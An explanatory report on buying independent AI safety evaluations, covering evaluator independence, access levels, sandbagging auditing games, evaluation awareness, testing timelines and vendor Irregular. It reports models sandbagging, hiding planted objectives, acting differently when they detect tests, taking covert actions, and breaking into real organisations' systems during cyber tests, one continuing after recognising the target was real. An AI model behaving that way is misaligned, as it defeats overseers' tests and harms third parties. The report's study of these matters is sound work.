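# Sourcing independent AI safety evaluation and interpretability research: vendors, institutes and funding

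## What is being bought, and why access and independence matter

Outside evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the testing and study of advanced AI models by organisations outside the company that built them. The most capable models, usually called frontier models, come from a handful of developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A developer tests its own models before release and often publishes some of the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. Developers also bring in outsiders, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says they do to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement expertise. Governments and the public also want outside evaluation so that they know whether to believe the developer.

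A useful evaluation needs access that only the developer can grant and a judgement that the developer does not control. Much of this looks like work that a developer could order from a vendor, meaning an organisation paid by the company it tests, but it is awkward for a developer to pay for an independent judgement.

### Three kinds of work

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as attack a network or help make a biological weapon. In an early example, researchers at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested for self-replication: whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and run copies of itself on it. According to a March 2024 TIME article, they gave the model every advantage they could, including prompts that drew out its best performance, tools for the job, and extra training on component tasks such as searching through large numbers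 of files. If the model still came nowhere near succeeding, they could be fairly confident that it would not succeed after release. The buyer of such a test hopes to learn whether a model needs safeguards, such as refusals of certain requests, and whether to release it at all.

Deception research is the study of whether a model hides its aims, actions or abilities from its developers. Researchers call the strategic form scheming, and one behaviour they look for is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail by making clear to it that high scores might block its deployment or trigger "unlearning", a procedure that removes an ability. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly.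 Apollo then read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and found marked signs in 52% of the samples that the model recognised a test of its alignment, against 0% in the comparison runs. The good scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look. A buyer of this research hopes to learn whether good behaviour in a test is a reliable guide to behaviour elsewhere.

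Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation to explain or predict its behaviour. Buyers hope it will give them a check that does not rely on the model's own words. A lie detector is a clear example. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell lies from honest replies in four large language models. Some probes used only the text of a reply, some also used the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, and some used the activity in the model's hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. Access to the first hidden layer brought the crucial gain, but more layers did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the training data.

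Some of these services are more mature than others. A capability test can come with a task list, a budget and a score. OpenAI's playbook for running and reporting such tests leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. Buyers of interpretability work are, for now, mostly commissioning research.

### How this differs from ordinary testing

AI models are inherently harder to test than a product like a kettle. A laboratory certifying a kettle has the kettle itself and a written standard to follow, and a rival laboratory can buy the same kettle and repeat the test. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, points out that the same input to a model can produce different outputs, and that an evaluator often cannot inspect how a model reached its answer the way a software auditor inspects code.

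The larger difference is commercial. The developer keeps the model, gives the evaluator temporary access to it, and usually picks the evaluator too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers grant non-public access mostly through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

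A developer can gain from a mild result, because a severe one may delay a release or call for costly safeguards. An evaluation can produce a mild result without anyone falsifying anything. When Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on a simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million, according to OpenAI. An evaluator with a tenth of that budget would have found the models less capable of attacking the network. Judgement calls matter as much as budget. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Reviewers then excluded successes that the model had reached through shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

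Developers have reasons to want testers to find flaws, since a flaw that the tester misses may later cause an incident for which the company is blamed. A sensible developer might therefore want private tests to be severe but published ones to be gentle, so it matters a great deal who controls the report.

### Five questions about independence

Independence has no unit of measurement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a sharp critique of the field, Bak-Coleman (2026) judges it by whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence, a test taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Five questions make that judgement easier.

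1. Who owns the evaluator? More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside a developer. They want no frontier AI company to own or govern such an evaluator. Rivals are a harder case. The Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has a standard called AEF-1 that rules out control by the company under test. As Bak-Coleman points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), it does not expressly rule out control by that company's competitor, though the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding.
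2. Who pays it? The crude danger is a fee that depends on the findings, which the letter's signatories reject. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry about a slower pressure: a small evaluator may come to live on regular contracts from one company. Donations do not settle the matter. Bak-Coleman objects that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund the charities behind many nonprofit evaluators.
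3. What other business does it have with the developer? Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it audited Enron's books, and Koivula and Tlaie blame those fees for its silence about the fraud. Staff can have business of their own, in the form of shares or the hope of a job. AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the same time. Bak-Coleman notes that this misses the employee who left last month and the one with an offer in hand, whereas the scientific journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. Some overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field: people with the necessary expertise will mostly have crossed paths with the companies, as Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR.
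4. Who sets the scope? Somebody chooses the model, the risks, the questions and the methods. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating the company's choices. Help from the developer can make a test harder, however. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on drawing the strongest performance out of its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool.
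5. Who controls publication? The letter's signatories accept redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. A developer with a wider veto could commission several tests and publish the kindest.

### Four parts of access

Access to a model ranges from black-box, where the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, to white-box, where it can also inspect or change the model's weights and internal activations. (Weights are numbers set during training; activations are the values the model computes from them as it works.) Much of the useful access falls between the two. An evaluator may get the chain of thought, earlier checkpoints (copies the developer saved during training), or a helpful-only model, which answers every request so that refusals do not hide what it can do. *Expanding External Access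 To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts such arrangements into graded levels.

Internal information shows evaluators what they cannot learn by querying a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use and how the company responds to a warning. To judge these procedures, an evaluator needs logs, training records and written policies. It also needs to talk to the company's staff, because what happens just before a launch may differ greatly from the written policy. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter ask for candid one-on-one conversations with the relevant employees.

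Outside evaluators also need enough time. They often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the model Astra and cut down its plans to fit, but then received four, NPR reported. AEF-1 gives 20 as the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs. Evaluators also need access early, because a developer's own staff may use a model long before release, and a test of the final checkpoint comes too late to catch harm that begins during that internal use.

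### Why access and independence pull against each other

Developers have decent reasons to be cautious about giving access. It can expose trade secrets and personal data, and Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even ordinary query access to extract training data and to train rival models on the answers. A developer that opens its weights or logs therefore normally wants an evaluator it trusts, a confidentiality agreement and security controls, any of which can reduce the evaluator's independence.

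AI companies are more likely to trust an evaluator who is easy to deal with. METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It says it takes no other payment from them. Refusing fees therefore removes one pressure on an evaluator, but the fear of losing access remains.

Confidentiality terms can also cover the evaluator's report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers must get written approval before they publish, and the confidential material includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work product that came from using them. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit refusals to those grounds.

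Security controls can require evaluators to work at the developer's offices. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some of the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive agreement. This protects the material, but the rest of the team then has to rely on their colleagues' account of it.

A paid expert with deep access may find more than an unpaid outsider. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. The case for deep access is strongest when testing for deception. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model that can deceive and can also recognise a test might appear harmless throughout an evaluation and act differently once in use. Payment also does not always make reviewers less critical. OpenAI, which offers compensation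 to all its outside assessors, asked some of them to review its worst-case experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. Few outsiders could have run such experiments. By OpenAI's account, the reviewers' comments changed the final procedure.

This argument gives readers more reason to trust bad news than good news. When a paid insider reports a serious flaw, readers have little reason to suspect that the fee influenced the finding, since it goes against the interests of whoever paid. A clean result from the same person deserves more suspicion, because it is what a developer would most like to publish. The value of deep access also depends on what is being tested. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, extra data and computing power mattered more than access for measuring a model's fairness between two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer that doctored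 its answers.

### Who supplies the work

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, by one estimate that NPR reports. A commercial company sells its testing, and its main customers may be the firms it judges. A nonprofit can refuse developers' money and live on donations, but then its donors may influence it. Government institutes use public money and can pool their methods, as the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) do, but each answers to a government with its own aims. University researchers don't depend on selling evaluations, but they seldom have the computing power for the largest experiments. The developer's own team has the deepest access and the least independence. At the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the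 evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

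## What deeper access lets an evaluator find out

Deeper access takes up the developer's staff time and exposes its secrets, so evaluators need to show that it improves their findings. The evidence so far is mixed. Evaluators allowed to train a model have found abilities that ordinary questioning missed, but those given access to a model's activations have often had more data than they knew how to use.

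### Three levels of access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* offers a definition with three levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. In the table, fine-tuning means extra training on chosen examples, and gradients are numbers that show how a small change to each weight would alter the model's output.

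| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, safety filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word, the filters' responses | AL2 plus all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
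| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, system prompt, list and performance of safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | AL1 plus tool settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | AL2 plus the contents of the datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
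| What the evaluator can conclude | Basic assurance that the model has no obvious flaws | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | The most accurate estimate of risk, and a check on the developer's own results |

The paper recommends AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. It describes AL2 as feasible today because that level should not pose a great security risk, and existing safeguards can probably handle the risk that remains. Developers have already offered outsiders fine-tuning and word probabilities at various times. The paper reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying white-box access on a closed model.

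Definitions of the access levels still vary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2 instead of AL1. An evaluator who signs a contract for "AL1" access should therefore check that it lists the items included.

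### Why did the model score 20%?

Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks. It may be unable to do more, refusing, or sandbagging. Each explanation calls for a different decision. A model that can't do the tasks needs few safeguards against hacking, a model that refuses needs refusals that hold up against clever users, and a sandbagging model could start showing its hidden ability at any time.

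The simplest check is to test a helpful-only version of the model. If the original scored 20% and this version scores 60%, refusals were hiding much of the model's ability. If this version also scores 20%, the evaluator can largely rule out refusals as the cause, but not sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that training two sandbagging models to stop refusing requests improved neither model's scores.

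The chain of thought may show the model trying and failing to solve a problem, or finding the right answer and then giving a wrong one. A stated intention to underperform would be nearly conclusive evidence that the model did so deliberately. The absence of such a statement would not rule this out, since a model can underperform without writing down why.

An evaluator can test the ability directly by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a single correct solution and running the tasks again. One example can teach only a limited amount, so a jump in score from 20% to 70% would suggest that most of the ability was already there. A rise of ten points would be ambiguous, because a model already performing at its best can also gain from an example. Even a large jump does not show why the model had underperformed.

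Activations are the best evidence of whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. With a lie-detecting probe, an evaluator can check whether the model's internal state during the failed tasks resembles its state when it lies. A high probe score would make a strong case for sandbagging if the model's performance also jumped after fine-tuning. The score isn't enough by itself, because probes also respond to innocent quirks of style.

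An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous the model is could therefore learn most of what they need from a helpful-only version and fine-tuning (AL2). Activations matter more to someone who wants to know whether the model is deceptive.

### Two auditing games

Researchers test these methods in auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the aim of exploiting flaws in its reward system and trained it to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth team, whose failure Goyal and colleagues cite, could only query the model. This result favours deep access, but it depends on a single team's failure. A successful team also had the training data, so its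 success is not clear evidence for interpretability. The game also included no sound models designed to look flawed, so it provides little evidence of how often auditors would report a flaw in a sound model.

Taylor and colleagues, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, added such decoys. Their red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Both were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated a much weaker Llama model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag. Baobab overused double negatives, as did Oak, and Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was the weak model with extra layers that did nothing.

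A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours, or about a week's work for four people. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Much of the error came from prompting, because innocent models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, even in response to apparently random prompts.

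The probes gave a useful signal, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on it. Readings were high for Cedar across many tests, more consistently than for any other model. The team had some reason to doubt the probes, because double negatives set them off in Baobab and Oak and the team had no clean way to correct for this. The probes on Oak also failed the team's validation checks.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer raised Cedar's scores so sharply that the team caught it, and the same method helped to clear Maple. The final result was still only two out of five, because the team also dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. Training Oak on other tasks had not improved its hacking, and the team ran out of time to train it on the hacking exercises. Later analysis found that training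 on one example from those exercises would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Baobab, which was innocent, gained 10 points on science questions and remained under suspicion.

Fine-tuning was the most useful form of access in this game, followed by activations. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging, which proved easier than detecting it. Removing it would be enough for many release decisions, because once training has raised a model's score, the evaluator knows that the ability is easy to elicit, whether or not the model was sandbagging before.

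The results may not carry over to real sandbagging. Training may restore full performance more easily in a password-locked model than in one that has its own reasons to underperform. The red team also trained the behaviour in directly, so the blue team had no scheming to read in the chain of thought, and in that respect a real case might be easier to catch. The rules also barred the red team from training its models to defeat white-box detectors, although earlier research has shown that this is possible.

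### More tools do not always help

A game with one blue team cannot measure how much each tool contributes. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and further training had taught them all not to confess. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

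With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which steered the target's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads.

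In one case the investigator used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into components that people can label. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the labels pointed to government and regulation, and the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The labels pointed to the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator did not form the right hypothesis. It kept asking general questions about code and did not find the cheating.

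These results weaken the case for access to activations, though less than the averages suggest. The investigator was an AI model working to a fixed budget, the main results come from one base model, and the researchers had planted every flaw by narrow fine-tuning. The most successful black-box tools also required more access than a chat window provides, because the evaluator must be able to remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply. A developer could allow that without revealing any activations.

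The scores also depend on how researchers make the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar automated audit of models with planted biases. A black-box auditor found the bias more often in models that stated it more readily (correlation 0.79). A high success rate may therefore mean that the target readily stated its bias, and a model that had learned to hide an aim of its own would presumably say less.

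### The case for white-box access, and the security objection

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the audit institute AVERI, bases its argument on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and found that it took covert actions less often when it suspected a test. Removing its remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

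A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's activations found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. An evaluator who could see only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to a model's activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, as well as to its raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. Some developers can suppress a model's internal signals of evaluation awareness during their own tests, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer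 can show that this is unnecessary.

Apollo would benefit from this access, and its evidence supports some of the requests better than others. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit a model's reasoning, which is less than full white-box access. The Mythos Preview result better supports the request for access to activations. Anthropic's own staff produced it, and an outsider without the same access could not repeat it. White-box tools performed weakly in *AuditBench*, but the investigator there had to guess an unknown flaw from scratch, whereas Apollo already has a specific suspicion to check. Sheshadri and colleagues consider checking a hypothesis much easier than thinking of the right one, so the result weakens Apollo's case less than it may appear to.

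The main objection to deeper access is security. In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated each kind of access as low, medium or high risk for dangers such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. No kind of access was free of risk. Even plain queries carry a high risk of helping someone bypass a model's safeguards, and a medium risk of theft, since a rival can train a copy on the answers. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change them, which includes fine-tuning, is the most dangerous, but fine-tuning also worked best against sandbagging.

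The objection is weaker against the access Apollo asks for. The RUSI matrix puts activations and weights in the same category, but its high rating for theft assumes that someone copies the weights. An evaluator can study activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It can also fine-tune an isolated copy without changing the public model. Hurel and colleagues include sandboxed fine-tuning among their recommended controls. In their closest example of a leak through outside researchers, Meta gave approved researchers the LLaMA weight files themselves in 2023, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent.

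Some risk would remain, because word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients may help an attacker reconstruct parts of the model. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and much of their evidence comes from incidents that didn't involve evaluators. Their evidence is a stronger argument for careful controls than for refusing access.

Those controls can reduce an evaluator's independence. The RUSI study recommends logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, which would let a developer see what they are looking for. By contrast, the European code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. One compromise would be to log who connected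 and which files they opened, but not their inputs and the model's outputs.

### How long evaluators get

Deep access is of little use to an evaluator without time to use it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the periods given in system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked a sample by hand. The table shows a selection of the figures, which mix periods of access with periods of work. Many companies publish neither.

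| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
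| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and AL1, the lowest access level, requires the same. Only the GPT-5 test comes close. METR first received the model four weeks before release, but it is unclear whether its access lasted until then. The other tests in the table were too short to meet AL1. SecureBio had four business days with Astra in 2026, which suggests that testing periods have not grown much since.

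Other developers report longer evaluation periods. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind said its longest for Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither named the evaluators, so outsiders can't easily check these figures. When the survey asked for the deepest access each company had granted, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai named helpful-only or base models, and Google DeepMind named queries with the safety filters off. All of these are forms of black-box access.

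An evaluator given a week or less mostly has to run tests it has already built. This seriously limits deception research, where each new model may behave in ways that call for a new experiment. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and had only part of that time for testing. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment of the model. A larger fee would not have helped, because only Anthropic could have sent the model earlier or delayed the launch.

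## Commercial testing firms: Irregular and the market for cyber tests

Tests of hacking ability are the kind of outside evaluation most like an ordinary purchase. The clearest example of a vendor is Irregular, an Israeli company that has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In 2026, models from all four developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during Irregular's tests.

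### Irregular's business

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Lahav had worked on AI research at IBM, and Nevo in Google's research department. In September 2025 they announced the name Irregular and $80 million in funding. CTech reported that the venture capital firm Sequoia first invested $30 million, then joined Redpoint Ventures and several others a few weeks later in a second round of about $50 million. The company was then valued at $450 million.

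Irregular (2025) put its annual revenue in the millions of dollars, so its growth depended more on investors' money than on fees. Investors want a young company to grow, but Irregular has only a handful of frontier developers to sell to, and losing one would hurt the business. Sequoia's pitch for the company, quoted in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, was its "unprecedented access" to those developers, who could withdraw that access.

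OpenAI has cited Irregular's evaluations in its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. Google DeepMind researchers used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks, and the British government has worked with the company on testing models' cyber abilities. Irregular has also designed defences with Anthropic, and Nevo said in September 2026 that it was "assisting in their training" to make models safer, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). A company that helps to train a model and then tests it may end up evaluating its own work. A similar side business made Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron suspect, though nothing public suggests that Irregular's has distorted a result.

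### How a cyber test works

The developer and the vendor first agree on the scope. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Pattern Labs tested o3 in three areas: evading detection, attacking a simulated network and exploiting software flaws. The vendor then turns each area into a scenario. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its account of what went wrong in 2026, describes one in which a model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data. Irregular's clients and its own analysts had both named this as an important risk. It is sensible to involve the client because the developer knows which abilities would change its release decision, but this also gives the vendor little reason to look for threats the client would rather not examine.

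Irregular's engineers next build the environment. They simulate a company's network, invent a name for the company and hide the target data inside. They tell the model what data to find and where on the network it is. They also have to decide whether the model may use the internet. Real attackers use it, so a test without it may understate the danger, but a model with a connection can reach systems that belong to other people.

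The developer supplies the model, usually with some of its protections removed. OpenAI gives cyber testers versions both with and without safety mitigations. In the Anthropic tests that went wrong, the models ran without classifiers (separate programs that screen for misuse) but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models.

Irregular then normally runs thousands of simulations before a launch, on at least the new model and an older one for comparison. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to do this. Each run can last hundreds of turns, so people can read only a small share of what the models did.

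Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which can be simple to score. A run succeeds if the model retrieves a hidden piece of information, the "flag", and the vendor compares the number of successes with the older model's. The count is easy to check, but somebody still has to judge what it means outside the test. A model that captures twice as many flags as its predecessor is better at the exercise, but not necessarily twice as useful to a criminal. Founders' Daily Briefing's *Irregular raises $80M* reports that Irregular has also developed a framework called SOLVE for assessing how well models detect software vulnerabilities.

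The vendor reports to the developer, which decides what safeguards the model needs and what to make public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into a system card. It said it either agrees on excerpts with the evaluator or writes its own summary and shows it to the evaluator before release. An evaluator may also publish its own longer report after OpenAI has reviewed it, as Irregular did for GPT-5.

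### The terms OpenAI published

Contracts of this kind are mostly private, but OpenAI published excerpts from its own in November 2025, along with its payment policy. It offers every third-party assessor, its term for an outside evaluator, compensation in the form of money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results.

A vendor that has been paid in full for an unwelcome report may still worry about the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Cyber testers have few potential clients, so one that upsets OpenAI loses a large part of its market.

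Under the most important clause, suppliers may use their work for research and education but must first submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". A vendor can reach any conclusion and report it to OpenAI, but needs OpenAI's approval to tell anyone else. Readers of a published assessment therefore see only what OpenAI was willing to release, and have no way of knowing what else the evaluator found. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a vendor might not be able to explain why a report never appeared.

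One excerpt also ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets noncommercial researchers publish results from publicly available models without approval. OpenAI likewise told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish freely about tests they run independently on a released model. An evaluator whose report OpenAI had blocked could in principle repeat the work after launch. For cyber tests this is a poor substitute, because the public version has safeguards that were removed for the original test to measure the model's underlying ability. Any warning would also come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

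OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both concerns are legitimate, since a cyber report could reveal a way around a safeguard or misdescribe the version of the model tested, but neither requires a general right to refuse a report. A contract could protect secrets by letting the developer remove specified kinds of information, much as the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories propose. It could protect accuracy by letting the developer send corrections and publish a reply, while the evaluator keeps final control of its own text. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after review. These are evidence that it approves detailed outside work, but an outsider would also need to know how often it has refused or softened a report, which the published reports can't show.

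### The tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched its own cyber tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude reached the internet through Irregular's test environment and then gained access to real systems. Three organisations were affected. Claude extracted credentials from one and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

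The prompts given to Claude described a simulation with no internet connection. The connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew until the search in July. The earliest incident was in April. In one scenario, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that happened to match a real web domain, so a model looking for the invented company could find a real one.

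Claude therefore had some excuse for treating what it found as part of the exercise, though the excuse is weaker in some cases. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that it was attacking a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

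OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test. Irregular had told OpenAI about this on 29 July. Meta then said, in a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model had also changed the company's internal systems.

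Google was the last of these developers to disclose. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, in The Business Times, reports that Google confirmed in mid-September, after a *Wall Street Journal* report, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google said it had made sure the companies knew and that the model had stopped in all three cases. It had not thought a public statement necessary because the model had done no damage, according to *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a report by the Romanian outlet Antena 3 that cites *The Guardian*. Irregular says it informed the relevant developers in late July, about seven weeks before Google's public confirmation.

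Irregular's own account, published in August, was disappointing. The company wrote that it had timed the account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented publicly. The account described the disclosures as one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic had said that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular gave no total number of incidents. It also quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. Lahav later told a London audience that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", and blamed human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported.

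### A vendor's mistake, or a hazard of the work?

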